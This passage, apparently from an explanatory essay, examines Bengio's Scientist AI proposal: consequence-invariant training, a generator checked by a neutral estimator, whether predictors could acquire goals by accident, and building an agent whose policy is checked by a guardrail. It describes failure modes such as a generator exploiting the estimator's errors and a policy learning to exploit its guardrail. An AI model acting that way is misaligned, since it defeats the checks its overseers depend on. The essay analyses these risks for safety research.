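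It is less clear whether a predictor can learn to reason well without the rewards that made language models better planners. The 2026 paper requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of using a prediction never influence how developers train the predictor. This rules out rewards that make the system prefer some future states of the world to others. Rewarding valid Blocksworld plans could be risky even though a program can check them without anyone carrying them out, because the reward still trains a network to reach goal states, and that tendency could carry over to other settings.

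Bengio and colleagues considered a similar worry in 2025, about agents trained in simulations. They replied that Scientist AI would maintain several hypotheses, keep no memory between questions, and answer all kinds of questions instead of only seeking actions that reach a goal. They also hoped that a world model could generate unlimited practice data, as self-play did for the Go program AlphaGo. The comparison is awkward because AlphaGo learned from winning and losing, and Bengio and colleagues themselves count a preference for winning as goal-directedness.

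Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide the work between two components. A generator reasons freely, much as reasoning-trained models do, and a neutral estimator judges the statements it produces. The estimator's training excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and planning objectives, but the generator need not meet the same safety standard. They compare this to proof systems in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The success of reasoning training suggests that a generator could add a great deal to an estimator's first guesses. But a generator that searches hard for convincing arguments may also find ones that exploit the estimator's mistakes.

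### Could a predictor acquire goals by accident?

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. The 2025 proposal adds an argument from simplicity. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a hidden goal that took ten bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered.

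The rarity of dangerous predictors isn't reassuring by itself, because good planners must also be extremely rare among random networks, and reasoning training still produced some. If anything protects Scientist AI, it is that its training doesn't push towards the dangerous cases. The 2026 paper makes this an explicit condition of its proof that dangerous predictors are improbable. It argues that without rewards for consequences, any connection between what training favours and what is dangerous would be accidental.

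Hubinger and colleagues argued that simplicity may instead favour networks that search, because one short search procedure can replace a long list of learned responses. A predictor under pressure to be compact might therefore learn to search. It might search only to make its predictions accurate, so this objection doesn't establish that the predictor would also have a goal about the world. But it does weaken the argument that anything resembling an agent would be too complicated to arise.

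### Turning the predictor into an agent

The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that if it did succeed, it would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Another objection is that companies want systems that act. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said this had been the biggest practical objection until recently.

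Bengio now plans to build an agent from the predictor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that an honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that these estimates can be used as a policy. Wiblin pointed out that critics had once objected to how easily a predictor could be turned into an agent. Bengio agreed that his design does essentially that, and said the main danger is a policy that learns to exploit errors in its guardrail. He would train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network given different questions, and have it reject actions when its estimate of the risk is uncertain.

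LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this research, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the published safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Using the same network to propose plans and check their safety also means that one error can affect both steps. If the network wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, it may recommend a plan that releases the chemical and then approve the plan as safe. Rejecting uncertain cases helps only if the network assigns some uncertainty to the mistaken prediction.
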